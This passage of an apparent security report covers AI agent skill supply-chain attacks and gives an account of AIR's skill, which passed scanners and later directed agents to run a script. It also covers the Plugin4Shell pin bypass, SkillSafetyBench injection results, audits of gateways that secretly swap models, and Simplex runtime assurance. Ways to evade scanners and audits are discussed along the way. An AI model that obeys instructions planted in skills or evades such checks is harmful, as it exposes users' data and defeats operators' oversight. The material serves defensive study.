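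Operators can test how much their agents depend on wording by swapping the descriptions of two equivalent tools and rerunning old requests. If the agent switches to the other tool, the seller's wording determines its choice. The result holds only for the descriptions tested. Shi and colleagues note that an MCP server can change a tool's description after the agent has approved it, so operators should keep a copy of the approved text and repeat the test when the description changes.

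## A fake skill that passed review and reached agents

In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a skill that every scanner it tried had marked as safe. After people installed it, AIR changed the skill's behavior by rewriting a web page that the skill linked to. The skill's files stayed the same, so checking them against a saved copy of the approved text, a sensible precaution with tool descriptions, would not have revealed the change.

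### From stored routines to skill libraries

Skill libraries began with agents that wrote their own skills. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. It wrote programs to do things such as craft a tool, and saved each one with a description once GPT-4 had checked that it achieved its goal. For a new task, Voyager searched the descriptions and retrieved the five closest programs. The same system wrote, tested and used every skill, so outsiders had no easy way to plant one.

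People often install skills that strangers wrote. A skill is a folder whose main file contains a name, a short description and instructions. Some folders also include scripts and reference documents. An agent sees only the names and descriptions until a task seems to match one. It then reads that skill's full instructions and may open the other files, run the scripts or visit the web pages they mention.

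The security company Akamai explains that loading skills this way saves space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once.

Selection therefore happens twice, first when a person chooses which skills to install and again when the agent chooses among them. A persuasive description can help a skill at the second step, just as it helps a tool. Both choices matter because a loaded skill is powerful. Agents follow its instructions with roughly the authority of a user's own request, according to The Hacker News (2026). Red Hat (2026) warns that the components of a Claude Code plug-in, a package that can include skills, run with all of the user's permissions.

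### AIR's landing-page skill

AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview users about their brand and build them a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a marketplace hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The marketplace had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes). It accepted the skill after a few days, so people who found the skill there saw the marketplace's star count. AIR also ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

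AIR tried scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and the skill marketplace skills.sh. They examined the skill's files, which contained no malicious code. The skill sent agents to a documentation page on a domain that AIR owned for setup instructions, and the link at first led to Google's real documentation. AIR later replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

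In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, the developer Hoppe (2026) found that an honest author could have written all of the file's instructions for a new product that was still changing. Only the web address was wrong, and noticing that required knowing where Google keeps its documentation. A scanner better at spotting suspicious wording would probably have passed the skill too. Looking up who owned the domain would have been more useful.

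### Which claims others could confirm

| Claim | Evidence beyond AIR's word |
|---|---|
| The marketplace accepted the skill | Hoppe traced the submission and its review on GitHub, and the file was still there in September |
| The scanners judged only the submitted files | The Hacker News confirmed this, and the security firm Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier |
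| The skill reached about 26,000 agents | None |
| Some of those agents were on corporate accounts | None |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | None |

AIR counted the agents by the email addresses that the script sent back, so nobody else has the data. The count might include the same person more than once. In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described the June result as having "seized control of over 26,000 agents", although the script had only collected addresses. An attacker who can run a script has a foothold, but the damage depends on what each agent can access.

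AIR also sells a firewall that vets skills and plugins, and has raised $50 million, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. The Hacker News pointed out that AIR's June report ended with a pitch for its own managed marketplace.

The main finding is that the reviewers approved one set of instructions and the agents followed another. This doesn't depend on the disputed number of agents, and would hold even if the skill had reached only 26.

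### What was reviewed and what runs

Programmers have long called this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program uses it as if the check still held. With skills, weeks or months can pass between the check and the use, and any of several people can make the change.

The owner of a linked page can rewrite it, as AIR did, even if the skill's author has no part in it. Manifold Security found that placeholder web domains, the kind that authors put in examples, were redirecting some visitors to scams, and that 349 skills mentioned such domains (Ahmed, 2026, *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*). The redirects were cloaked, meaning that different visitors could see different pages, so a scanner that followed the links might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills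 that fetch outside pages are risky because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

The publisher can also change the skill itself. Zenity Labs found attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords and other credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads. The email tool postmark-mcp also turned malicious after fifteen clean releases.

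An outsider can also take over the repository (online project folder) where a skill is stored. AIR says it found 925 skills, in use on 134,000 agents, that outsiders could hijack this way.

In all these cases, a selection record that gave only the skill's name would show nothing wrong.

### How pinning should work

Pinning is the usual answer to changes in the skill itself. Someone reviews one version of a plugin and the marketplace records that version's *commit hash*, a string of 40 characters that the version-control program Git calculates from the files and their history. Changing a single character in any file produces a different hash. If $h$ is the recorded hash and $H$ is the calculation, the agent should install the plugin only when

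$$H(\text{the code that arrived}) = h$$

If a plugin isn't pinned to a specific version, a user who reinstalls it gets whatever version is current. Red Hat warns that a single malicious change can therefore reach everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

Pinning covers only the files inside a skill's package. It would not have stopped AIR's June demonstration, because those files never changed and the hash would still have matched. The insurance company could also save its own reviewed copy of any outside documentation a skill needs and block its agents from fetching instructions elsewhere.

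Pinning also delays security fixes. A fixed version has a new hash, so users stay on the old version until somebody reviews the new one. A company that pins its skills therefore has to keep reviewing updates, or it will be protected from malicious ones but left running code with known flaws.

### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, AIR reported that four widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plugin but never calculated the hash of what they received. Git could interpret the request in more than one way, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make it deliver different code. The agent would install that code and report a clean install of the pinned version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

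The repair is very small. As Constantin (2026) explained in *Plugin4Shell*, the agent has to look up which version it actually received and stop if that doesn't match the pin. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account of the fixes with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Status in late September 2026 | What the vendor had made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes did not mention the fix |
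| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes included the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google was retiring the product for most users |

AIR had reported the flaw to all four companies in June. Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June, and AIR tested OpenAI's fix on 12 August. By 18 September, none of the four had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for tracking vulnerabilities. A company that used release notes to decide which updates were urgent could easily have stayed on a vulnerable version of Claude Code.

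AIR called Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the world of AI agents, but its own June demonstration had already used a marketplace to reach agents. Its headline claim that the flaw affected "millions of agents" refers to agents that had the flaw, not agents that somebody attacked. The attack required no action from the victim, but the attacker needed control of a plugin's repository, perhaps by being its author or stealing a maintainer's account.

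Whether the attack worked also depended on where the plugin was stored. GitHub rejects a step that the attack needs against three of the agents, and only the Gemini CLI variant gets around this. If most plugins are on GitHub, as seems likely, those three agents were much less exposed than the number of vulnerable installations suggests. AIR mentions GitHub's restriction only when suggesting, as a partial remedy, that marketplaces refuse plugins stored elsewhere.

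The flaw is still serious because it affected the most careful customers, who had reviewed a plugin, pinned it and relied on the agent to enforce the pin. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to later changes in the repository. Nobody outside could have learned from the pin that this was untrue, because it recorded only what the agent was supposed to install. A selection record would help here only if it contained a hash of the installed files, which customers can calculate themselves without relying on the agent's report.

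Shared formats make it more important to get such checks right. In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and two other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common way to package skills, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). The format lets developers write a plugin once for many agents, and it lets attackers do the same with malicious plugins.

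### How many skills are malicious

Over a few days in February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal detected hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. Some installed programs that steal passwords or give an attacker remote access, according to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026). By October, the company had analysed 35,878 submitted skills for *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

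Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984 from major marketplaces, or 1.9%. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the security company ESET examined about 900,000 skills and classed more than 3,000 as malicious, or about 0.3%. The companies examined different collections and may have defined "malicious" differently, so the lower rate doesn't show that skills became safer between the two surveys.

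Neither rate is the chance that an agent will load a malicious skill. That chance also depends on how often people install each skill and how often agents choose it. If one skill in 300 is malicious and all skills are equally popular, malicious ones account for 0.3% of loads. If malicious skills are ten times as popular as the others, they account for 3.2%. AIR used advertising and borrowed stars to try to raise this share. Download counts such as Zenity's 1.7 million are a closer measure of how often agents load a skill, though automated systems can download the same skill many times.

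### What a scanner's verdict is worth

Scanners flag far more skills than turn out to be malicious. ESET marked about 25,000 skills as suspicious, roughly eight for each one it called malicious. Snyk found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of its sample, or about 530 skills, seven times the number of confirmed malicious ones. Many of these warnings may be justified, since attackers can exploit a carelessly written skill, so we can't calculate the scanners' false-alarm rates from these figures. People still have to sort through a large number of flagged skills.

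As with the classifier in Codex, even an accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms. If one skill in 300 is malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills, about 94% of its warnings will be false. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would anger many authors, and one that reviewed each by hand would need a large staff.

Using several scanners offers limited protection. The Hacker News cites research that found scanners often disagree because each evaluates a skill in isolation, without its external links or later changes. Blocking a skill only when all the scanners flag it would reduce false alarms but let more malicious skills through, while blocking it when any scanner flags it would do the opposite. Neither rule would have caught AIR's skill, because it passed all the scanners.

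Trail of Bits also pointed out that an attacker can keep revising a skill until it passes a scanner, which checks only one fixed package at a time. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence that a skill is safe when the skill comes from a stranger than when it comes from a colleague who had no reason to try to get it past the scanner.

### SkillSafetyBench

Since some malicious skills will get through, it matters what agents do after loading one. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 155 cases built from 47 ordinary tasks. In every case the user's request is harmless, and the attack is in the skill's instructions or in the material around it, such as helper scripts, reference documents or the agent's saved memory. After each run, a program written for that case checks for evidence of the unsafe action, such as leaked text in a finished document. Three experts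 reviewed every case and its checking program.

Attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases against Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the lowest rate, and in 50.3% against Codex running GLM-5.1, the highest. The software around the model made a large difference in some pairings. GLM-5.1 acted unsafely in 78 of the 155 cases in Codex and 52 in Claude Code, while the counts for MiniMax-M2.7 differed by one case between the two programs. A safety score for a model alone would therefore not have predicted how it behaved in a particular agent.

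The average success rate also depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| What the attack tried to exploit | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Trust in misleading examples, summaries or documents | 58.7% |
| Confusion about what the agent was authorised to do | 49.3% |
| Memory and other records that last beyond the task | 46.6% |
| The agent's finished work and where it sent that work | 41.6% |
| Compromised data sources, models or software packages | 20.1% |
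| Compromised programs that run the agent's code | 19.2% |

Jin and colleagues suggest that agents treat changes to the software they run more cautiously than misleading text that seems relevant to the task. AIR's demonstration used both, since a false documentation page led the agent to run a script.

Some attacks succeeded even though the agent finished the user's task, so completing the task doesn't show that the skill was safe. But attacks also made completion less likely. On 60 of the cases, they reduced the share of tasks that Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed from 50% to 31.7%.

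The researchers also tried two defences on those 60 cases. Giving Codex trusted rules about which material to believe made the attacks succeed less often, but Codex also completed fewer tasks. In Claude Code, runtime checks blocked several risky actions but did not lower the attacks' overall success rate, possibly because other routes to the harm remained open.

The benchmark mostly measures $f$ in the failure-rate formula, or how badly things go once the harmful material is in place. It provides little evidence about $s$, how often an agent would choose that skill from a large library, because only four of the 155 cases concern deceptive routing or discovery. The models tested are also several releases old, so current agents may do better.

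The rates also depend on the test. Vaughan describes a separate experiment in which Yang and colleagues tried 2,826 malicious skill files and reported success rates of about 96% against Gemini CLI. In SkillSafetyBench, the rate for Gemini CLI running Gemini 3 Flash was 48.4%. The two studies used different attacks, so neither number is a general measure of how safe Gemini CLI is.

### Harmless skills that do harm together

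*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes skills that are harmless alone but can do harm when an agent uses them together. A scanner that examines each skill separately can't detect this, however good it is. Pinning the skills' files doesn't help either, because they are the same files the reviewer approved.

SkillSafetyBench removed the supporting files from some of its cases and left the attack in the skill's text. Attacks then succeeded far less often in the cases where those files had been essential, because the harm there came from the text and the files together.

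The marketplace that accepted AIR's skill has 156 skills, which form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 groups of three. That is far too many combinations to test in advance, and users may also add skills from elsewhere.

But an agent loads only a few skills for each task, and the combination is known by the time it loads them. The insurance company's assistant might load one skill for reading claim files and another for publishing web pages. Both could be on the approved list, and the company would find the problem only by checking what they could do together, such as put a customer's medical details online. The selection record would have to list every skill loaded during the session, because an agent can still act on instructions it read an hour earlier. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, a skill it loaded last week may also affect what it does.

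If the company banned agents from loading a skill that reads private files together with one that sends data out, it would block a lot of useful work. Writing to a customer about a claim, for example, requires both. The check therefore has to consider which data would go to whom, and the company often can't know that until the agent has chosen its skills and proposed an action.

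## Auditing a router by statistical tests and by cryptographic proof

A company can review its own skills and keep copies of the approved files, but it can't inspect a router that somebody else runs. It sees only its request, the answer and the name of the model that supposedly wrote it. Researchers have developed two main ways to check such a router. One compares its answers with those of known models to work out which model wrote them. In the other, the router's operator commits to its rules in advance and supplies with each answer a mathematical proof that the router followed them. Neither method shows whether the router chose well. To find that out, an auditor needs to run old requests on the models the router passed over.

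### Paying for one model and getting another

Many customers reach language models through a gateway, a service that resells access to models from many companies. A gateway can make money by charging for an expensive model and using a cheap one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites evidence that this happens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that about 46% of the unofficial services it checked failed a test of the model's identity. One that claimed to offer GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

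Earlier audits mostly gave a yes-or-no verdict. *Model Equality Testing* (2025) tested whether a service's answers could have come from the same source as samples from the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also considered services that swap only some requests. It suggested that low swap rates were so hard to detect that customers might need trusted hardware instead.

### IRIS: identifying a model by its random numbers

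IRIS, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, asks a service for random digits, numbers or coin flips. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. For example, when OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b ran with minimal reasoning, 41% of its digit strings began with 274.

In the planning stage, the auditor collects answers from a trusted source of the advertised model and from models the gateway might use instead. A program turns each answer into 179 measurements, such as how often each digit appears, and a classifier learns to tell the models apart. A small pilot measures how quickly the classifier's errors shrink as answers accumulate, and IRIS uses that rate to set the number of probes (test requests) and the threshold for raising an alarm. It fixes both before contacting the gateway, so the auditor can't keep testing until something looks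 suspicious.

In the execution stage, IRIS sends that number of probes. To detect full substitution, where every answer comes from the wrong model, it measures how unlike the advertised model's output each answer looks and averages the results. If the average is above the threshold, IRIS raises an alarm and reports the model that best fits all the answers together.

The average barely moves if the gateway swaps only a small fraction of requests, which the researchers call dilution. IRIS therefore counts "tells", answers that the genuine model would rarely give. If the genuine model produces tells in a share $\alpha$ of its answers, the substitute in a share $q$, and the gateway in a share $f$, the estimated swap rate is

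$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the genuine model's answers and 65% of the substitute's are tells. If 23 of 100 probes return tells, the gateway is swapping about (23 − 5) / (65 − 5) = 30% of requests. When the auditor has no samples from the substitute, IRIS assumes that every answer from the substitute is a tell, which gives a minimum swap rate of (23 − 5) / (100 − 5), or about 19%.

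### How accurate IRIS is

Among 17 models available through OpenRouter, IRIS identified the right one 68% of the time from a single string of eight digits and 98% of the time from 32 strings. Dilution was harder to detect. The researchers created it by mixing real answers from pairs of models, then tested IRIS with 80 probes.

| Share of requests swapped | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
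| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

These figures leave out 54 of the 272 pairings because IRIS couldn't distinguish the two models well enough from single answers. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3. This is a serious gap because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious cheap substitute.

The planned number of probes was also often too low. In one check, the researchers aimed for a 90% chance of catching a 30% swap rate. The audits used 112 probes on average and caught 73% of the swaps. Only 18% of the pairings reached the target. The researchers blame the small samples used for planning, about 33 answers per pairing.

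An alarm shows that the answers differ from the reference, but the difference can have innocent causes. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of companies that served the same open model through OpenRouter. Some companies stored the model's weights less precisely to save money, but IRIS also distinguished companies that advertised the same precision. Changing a model's reasoning effort set off an alarm in 61% of audits. A customer who gets an alarm should therefore ask the gateway about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

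### Why rare swaps are so hard to catch

Even a perfect detector can't find a swap unless the router swaps one of the probes. If the router swaps a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests, the chance that it swaps at least one of $m$ probes is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

| Swap rate | Chance of a catch with 60 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Over 99.9% | 9 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
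| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.03% | 2% | About 10,000 |

A real detector needs more probes because it makes mistakes. At a swap rate of 0.03%, 10,000 probes would contain about three swapped answers. If the detector misjudged one genuine answer in 1,000, it would also produce about ten false tells. The auditor would need a very large sample of genuine answers to measure such a small error rate. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a single tell raises an alarm, even an auditor with 10,000 reference answers can use at most 166 probes while keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

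Halving the swap rate roughly doubles the number of probes needed when the two models' typical outputs are clearly different, and quadruples it when they overlap.

The formula also assumes that the router swaps requests at random. A router that swapped only questions about chip design could answer a million requests for random digits without swapping any of them, so such probes might never catch a safeguard like the one Anthropic hid in Fable 5. The auditor would have to guess the subject and write probes about it, which IRIS does not do.

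A gateway could also detect the probes and send them to the advertised model. A simple text classifier detected all 13 plain requests for random strings and three of four reworded ones. The researchers suggest hiding the probe in an ordinary task, for example by asking for a few random digits at the start of the answer. They acknowledge that a router that could detect the purpose of the request could still evade the test.

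Swapping in bursts makes detection harder too, because neighbouring probes no longer give independent evidence. In a simulation with a 30% swap rate, bursts of about 16 requests reduced detection from 100% to 77%.

### Marking the reasoning summary

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) presents SumMark, a method that hides a mark in these summaries.

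A trusted auditor secretly assigns each model a list of about 30% of its vocabulary. A small add-on makes the model favour words from its list when it writes summaries. To check a summary, the auditor counts the listed words and compares the total with the claimed model's usual count.

In tests on four small open models, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%, SumMark caught an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on code. It works on ordinary responses, so it could reveal substitutions aimed at one subject if the auditor saw responses on that subject.

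The provider has to use the add-on, and it could still cheat. Translating the summaries into a second language and back reduced average detection to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute model trained to imitate the marked summaries passed as the claimed model 63% of the time. Because SumMark checks only the summary, a provider could cheat more easily by having the advertised model write the short summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

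### VeriRouter: proving that the router followed its rules

*VeriRouter*, also from October 2026, requires the router's operator to supply evidence with each answer. It is designed for independent companies that route requests to models run by others.

The router keeps a private library of example requests, each labelled with a model. When a request arrives, the router finds the most similar examples, and the models they are labelled with are eligible to answer. VeriRouter uses three tools to check this process without revealing the library.

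A *commitment* is a short code that the operator computes from the library and publishes. Nobody can work out the library from the code, but if the operator later uses a different library, the mismatch will show.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Here the statement is roughly "a search of the committed library makes this model eligible for your request". The customer's software can check the proof without seeing the library.

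A *serving certificate* is a digital signature from the company that runs the model. It links the model's name, its answer, and a commitment to the exact request the model received.

| What a dishonest router might do | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Select an ineligible model | Send a medical question to a cheap model while charging for a specialist one | The proof of selection |
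| Rewrite the request without endorsement | Delete a customer's instruction or add a sponsor's message | A second proof, which shows that the customer's messages are intact and any additions come from a committed list |
| Relay the answer unfaithfully | Alter the answer, or present a cheap model's work as a premium model's | The serving certificate |

The second proof allows additions because routers often add standing instructions or formatting for good reasons. The customer learns that any additions came from the endorsed list, but not which ones the router used.

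### Who still has to be trusted

*VeriRouter* assumes that the router may cheat in any way, but that the companies running the models are honest and don't collude with it. It also needs an independent auditor to read the private library and the list of permitted additions, check that they match the commitments, and sign them. The auditor can do this once for each version, and the proofs then cover the individual requests.

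The assumption about collusion rules out some of the most widely used routers. OpenAI and Anthropic run both their models and the software that switches between them, so the company under suspicion would also sign the certificate. The VeriRouter paper says such cases need other evidence, such as trusted hardware or a proof that the model itself ran correctly.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) takes the hardware approach. The gateway processes requests in a protected environment that can attest which program is running, and that program enforces limits on the first model, the service address and any fallback. Customers have to trust the hardware and its maker. The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro system and handled live requests along a single route.

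### What the proofs cost

On a cloud server with 32 virtual processors, the selection proof took an average of 21.92 seconds and the rewriting proof 4.24 seconds. The fastest general-purpose proof system that completed the selection task needed nearly eight hours.

The server can work on the proofs while the model writes its answer, so customers wait for only part of the proving time. In tests on multi-turn conversations, *VeriRouter* added 4.08 seconds to an average response time of 28.68 seconds, or about 14%. The relative delay was greater for short answers because the server had less time to work on the proofs while the model was writing. The customer's software checked the evidence in about 12 milliseconds.

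Customers can reduce the average delay to 0.11 seconds by keeping one model for the whole conversation, because then only the first message needs a selection proof. But if a conversation starts with a greeting and moves on to a difficult insurance claim, the model chosen for the greeting has to handle the claim.

### A valid proof of a bad choice

*VeriRouter* does not establish whether the committed rules are good. An operator could label every example in the library with the cheapest model, and every proof would still be valid. The auditor is supposed to catch this before endorsing the library, but *VeriRouter* does not specify how to judge whether the labels are sensible.

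Good labels still leave the operator some freedom. A search returns several similar examples, whose labels may include both a strong model and a weak one, and the proof accepts either. Some routers use a second trained model to choose among the eligible models, but VeriRouter does not check that choice. An operator could therefore always pick the cheapest eligible model without breaking the rules.

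Commitments do make changes easier to notice, because an operator that changes the library has to publish a new commitment and get a new endorsement. If Microsoft's Foundry had worked this way, customers could have seen that the routing rules changed when new models joined the pool, even though the version number stayed the same.

### Replaying requests on the models not chosen

*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that normally only the selected model runs. An auditor who wants to judge the router's choices therefore has to rerun past requests on the other models, which is called *counterfactual replay*.

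In this invented example, the insurance company's router sends 90% of requests to a weak model. The auditor takes 200 requests that went to the weak model and 200 that went to the strong one, then runs all 400 on both models with the original instructions and documents. Graders judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Router's choice | Both models succeed | Only the strong model succeeds | Only the weak model succeeds | Both fail |
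|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 170 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Strong model | 120 | 60 | 4 | 16 |

The strong model would have prevented a failure in 20 of the 200 requests sent to the weak model, or 10%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The weak model would have been good enough for 124 of the 200 requests sent to the strong model, so the company overpaid for 62% of them. Across all traffic, about 9.2% of requests failed when the other model would have succeeded (90% × 10% + 10% × 2%).

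Taking 200 requests from each group gives the auditor enough evidence about both kinds of mistake, whereas a random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 requests that went to the strong model. The auditor should also run each model more than once, since its answers can vary.

The auditor also needs to know how much a better router could improve results. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) recommends measuring the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice for each request, and checking how often models tie for best. When they tie, the choice affects only cost and speed. *OrcaRouter* (2026) reports that on 8,400 prompts, the best single model scored 70.31 and perfect selection would have scored 80.72. A router scoring 75.5 would have closed half the gap.

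An operator who tries many routing policies on the same requests may pick one that did well by luck. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026) guards against this by using separate sets of requests to train the policies, choose one, audit it and test it. It then counts how often a policy is approved for deployment but fails the final test.

*RouteJudge* offers a form of replay that takes less computation because it reuses old records in which users compared two models. A new router gets a win if it picks the model users preferred and a loss if it picks the other. If it picks a model that wasn't in the comparison, RouteJudge skips the record. If 20 models appeared equally often, each would be in only a tenth of the comparisons, so most records would be useless for judging the choice of any one model.

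### Why replay is harder for agents

An auditor can fairly give another model a single question that a chatbot has already answered, because the answer doesn't change the question. But an agent's actions change what it sees next. If one model edits a file that another would have deleted, the auditor can infer little from the rest of the first model's log about what the second would have done.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this with two Qwen models fixing software bugs. The experiment stopped each run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the agent's working environment, and let the other model continue. For comparison, it also let the original model continue from the same point.

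After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the original log in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining steps in the old log matched the new run before the two diverged. An evaluator that relied on old logs missed all three successes that followed a switch to the stronger model and predicted two successes that didn't happen. The evidence about success is limited because the models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own.

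*TwinRouterBench* (2026) looks for the cheapest class of model that is good enough for each step of an agent's work. In a manual check of 64 steps, reviewers found one where a cheaper class would have been good enough. But according to Gonuguntla, the benchmark does not show how a different model would have changed the later steps.

For an agent, the auditor therefore has to recreate the situation at the moment of the choice and let each candidate finish the job. The insurance company would need test copies of its claims database and email system, so that a replay wouldn't send customers a second letter. The auditor would also need to rerun the original model, because one of the two models in Gonuguntla's experiment departed from its earlier actions in at least 90% of repeat runs.

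## The Simplex architecture and its trusted switch

An auditor who replays old requests finds bad choices after they have done harm, which is too late for a car or an aircraft, where one bad choice can cause a crash. Control engineers therefore built selectors that check each choice before it takes effect. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, puts a small switch between a capable but unverified controller and a simpler, trusted one. If a few assumptions hold, the system stays safe whatever the capable controller does.

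### Three parts and one rule

Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early version. According to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), the original aim was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

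The *advanced controller* normally runs the system. Today it is often a neural network that nobody can fully verify. The *baseline controller* can do less, but engineers can prove that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in time. The *decision module* switches between the two. Simplex is a form of *runtime assurance*, which engineers use when they can't fully verify a system's parts beforehand. It keeps the system safe by monitoring it in operation and intervening.

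*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. A delivery robot's baseline controller might only be able to stop the robot. A second copy of the same neural network would be a worse backup, because both copies could make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as the reason for pairing different algorithms.

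In this report's terms, the decision module is a selector with two candidates. A model router has to predict which candidate will do better. The decision module only has to work out whether the baseline controller could still keep the system safe after the advanced controller's next command. A state from which the baseline controller can do so is *recoverable*. If $x$ is the current state, $u$ the advanced controller's proposed command, $f(x,u)$ the state it would lead to, $\beta(x)$ the baseline controller's command and $R$ the set of recoverable states, the rule is

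$$\text{command}=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } f(x,u)\in R\\ \beta(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Checking that the next state is safe would not be enough, because moving objects have inertia. A car doing 100 km/h one metre from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

This illustration uses the stopping-distance formula that *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies to a small rover. A vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its advanced controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The decision module checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. The baseline controller brakes as hard as it can.

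A vehicle that brakes at rate $a$ from speed $v$ stops in $v^2/(2a)$, here 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. But a gap of 40 metres is too small to leave the advanced controller in charge, because it could accelerate until the next check:

- In 0.1 seconds the vehicle would cover 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres.
- Its speed would rise to 20.2 m/s.
- From that speed it would need 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.80 metres to stop.

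The module may therefore leave control with the advanced controller only if the gap is at least 2.01 + 40.80 metres, or about 42.8 metres. At 41 metres the vehicle could still stop if it braked at once, but if the module let the advanced controller accelerate for one more step, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

The required gap depends heavily on what the engineers assume:

| Change to the example | Gap needed |
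|---|---|
| None | 42.8 m |
| The module knows that the next command will hold the speed steady | 42.0 m |
| The brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 53.0 m |
| The module checks once a second | 69.4 m |

### Why safety does not depend on the advanced controller

By definition, no recoverable state is unsafe, and the baseline controller's commands always lead from one recoverable state to another. At every step, the module either accepts a command that leads to a recoverable state or uses the baseline controller's command, which does the same. If the system starts in a recoverable state, every later state is therefore also recoverable, and so safe.

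The proof makes no assumption about the advanced controller, so it holds even if that controller is badly trained or under an attacker's control. An attacker could still slow the system down by proposing bad commands, which would keep the baseline controller in charge. Codex's fallback to a weaker model when hacking is suspected looks similar, but OpenAI offers no proof that the weaker model is safe, and the switch depends on a classifier that can be wrong.

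The guarantee covers only the safety property that the engineers wrote down. In the example, the rule stops the vehicle from hitting the obstacle. If the vehicle brakes hard, a following car might still hit it from behind, which the proof does not cover.

The module also needs a model that correctly predicts the effect of each command, and such a model is rarely available for a language agent. Its sensors must report the true state. If the sensor overstated the gap by one metre, the vehicle could hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s. An outsider who gains little by attacking the advanced controller might therefore attack the sensors. The module must also finish its check and complete the switch on time. If the vehicle kept accelerating for an extra 0.1 seconds, the required gap would rise to 45.7 metres.

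### Handing control back

In the original design, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed off until somebody re-enabled it by hand, so one mistake could leave a robot on its baseline controller for the rest of the mission. Neural Simplex, the version by Phan and colleagues, automatically returns control to the neural network and retrains it in the meantime.

If the neural network regained control as soon as the danger passed, the two controllers might switch back and forth many times a second. Neural Simplex therefore sets a stricter condition for the network to regain control than to keep it. At full speed, its simulated rover had to stay at least 0.41 metres from any obstacle, or the baseline controller took over. The network regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which ruled out another switch for the next four steps. The return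 condition doesn't affect the safety proof, because the module still checks every command afterwards.

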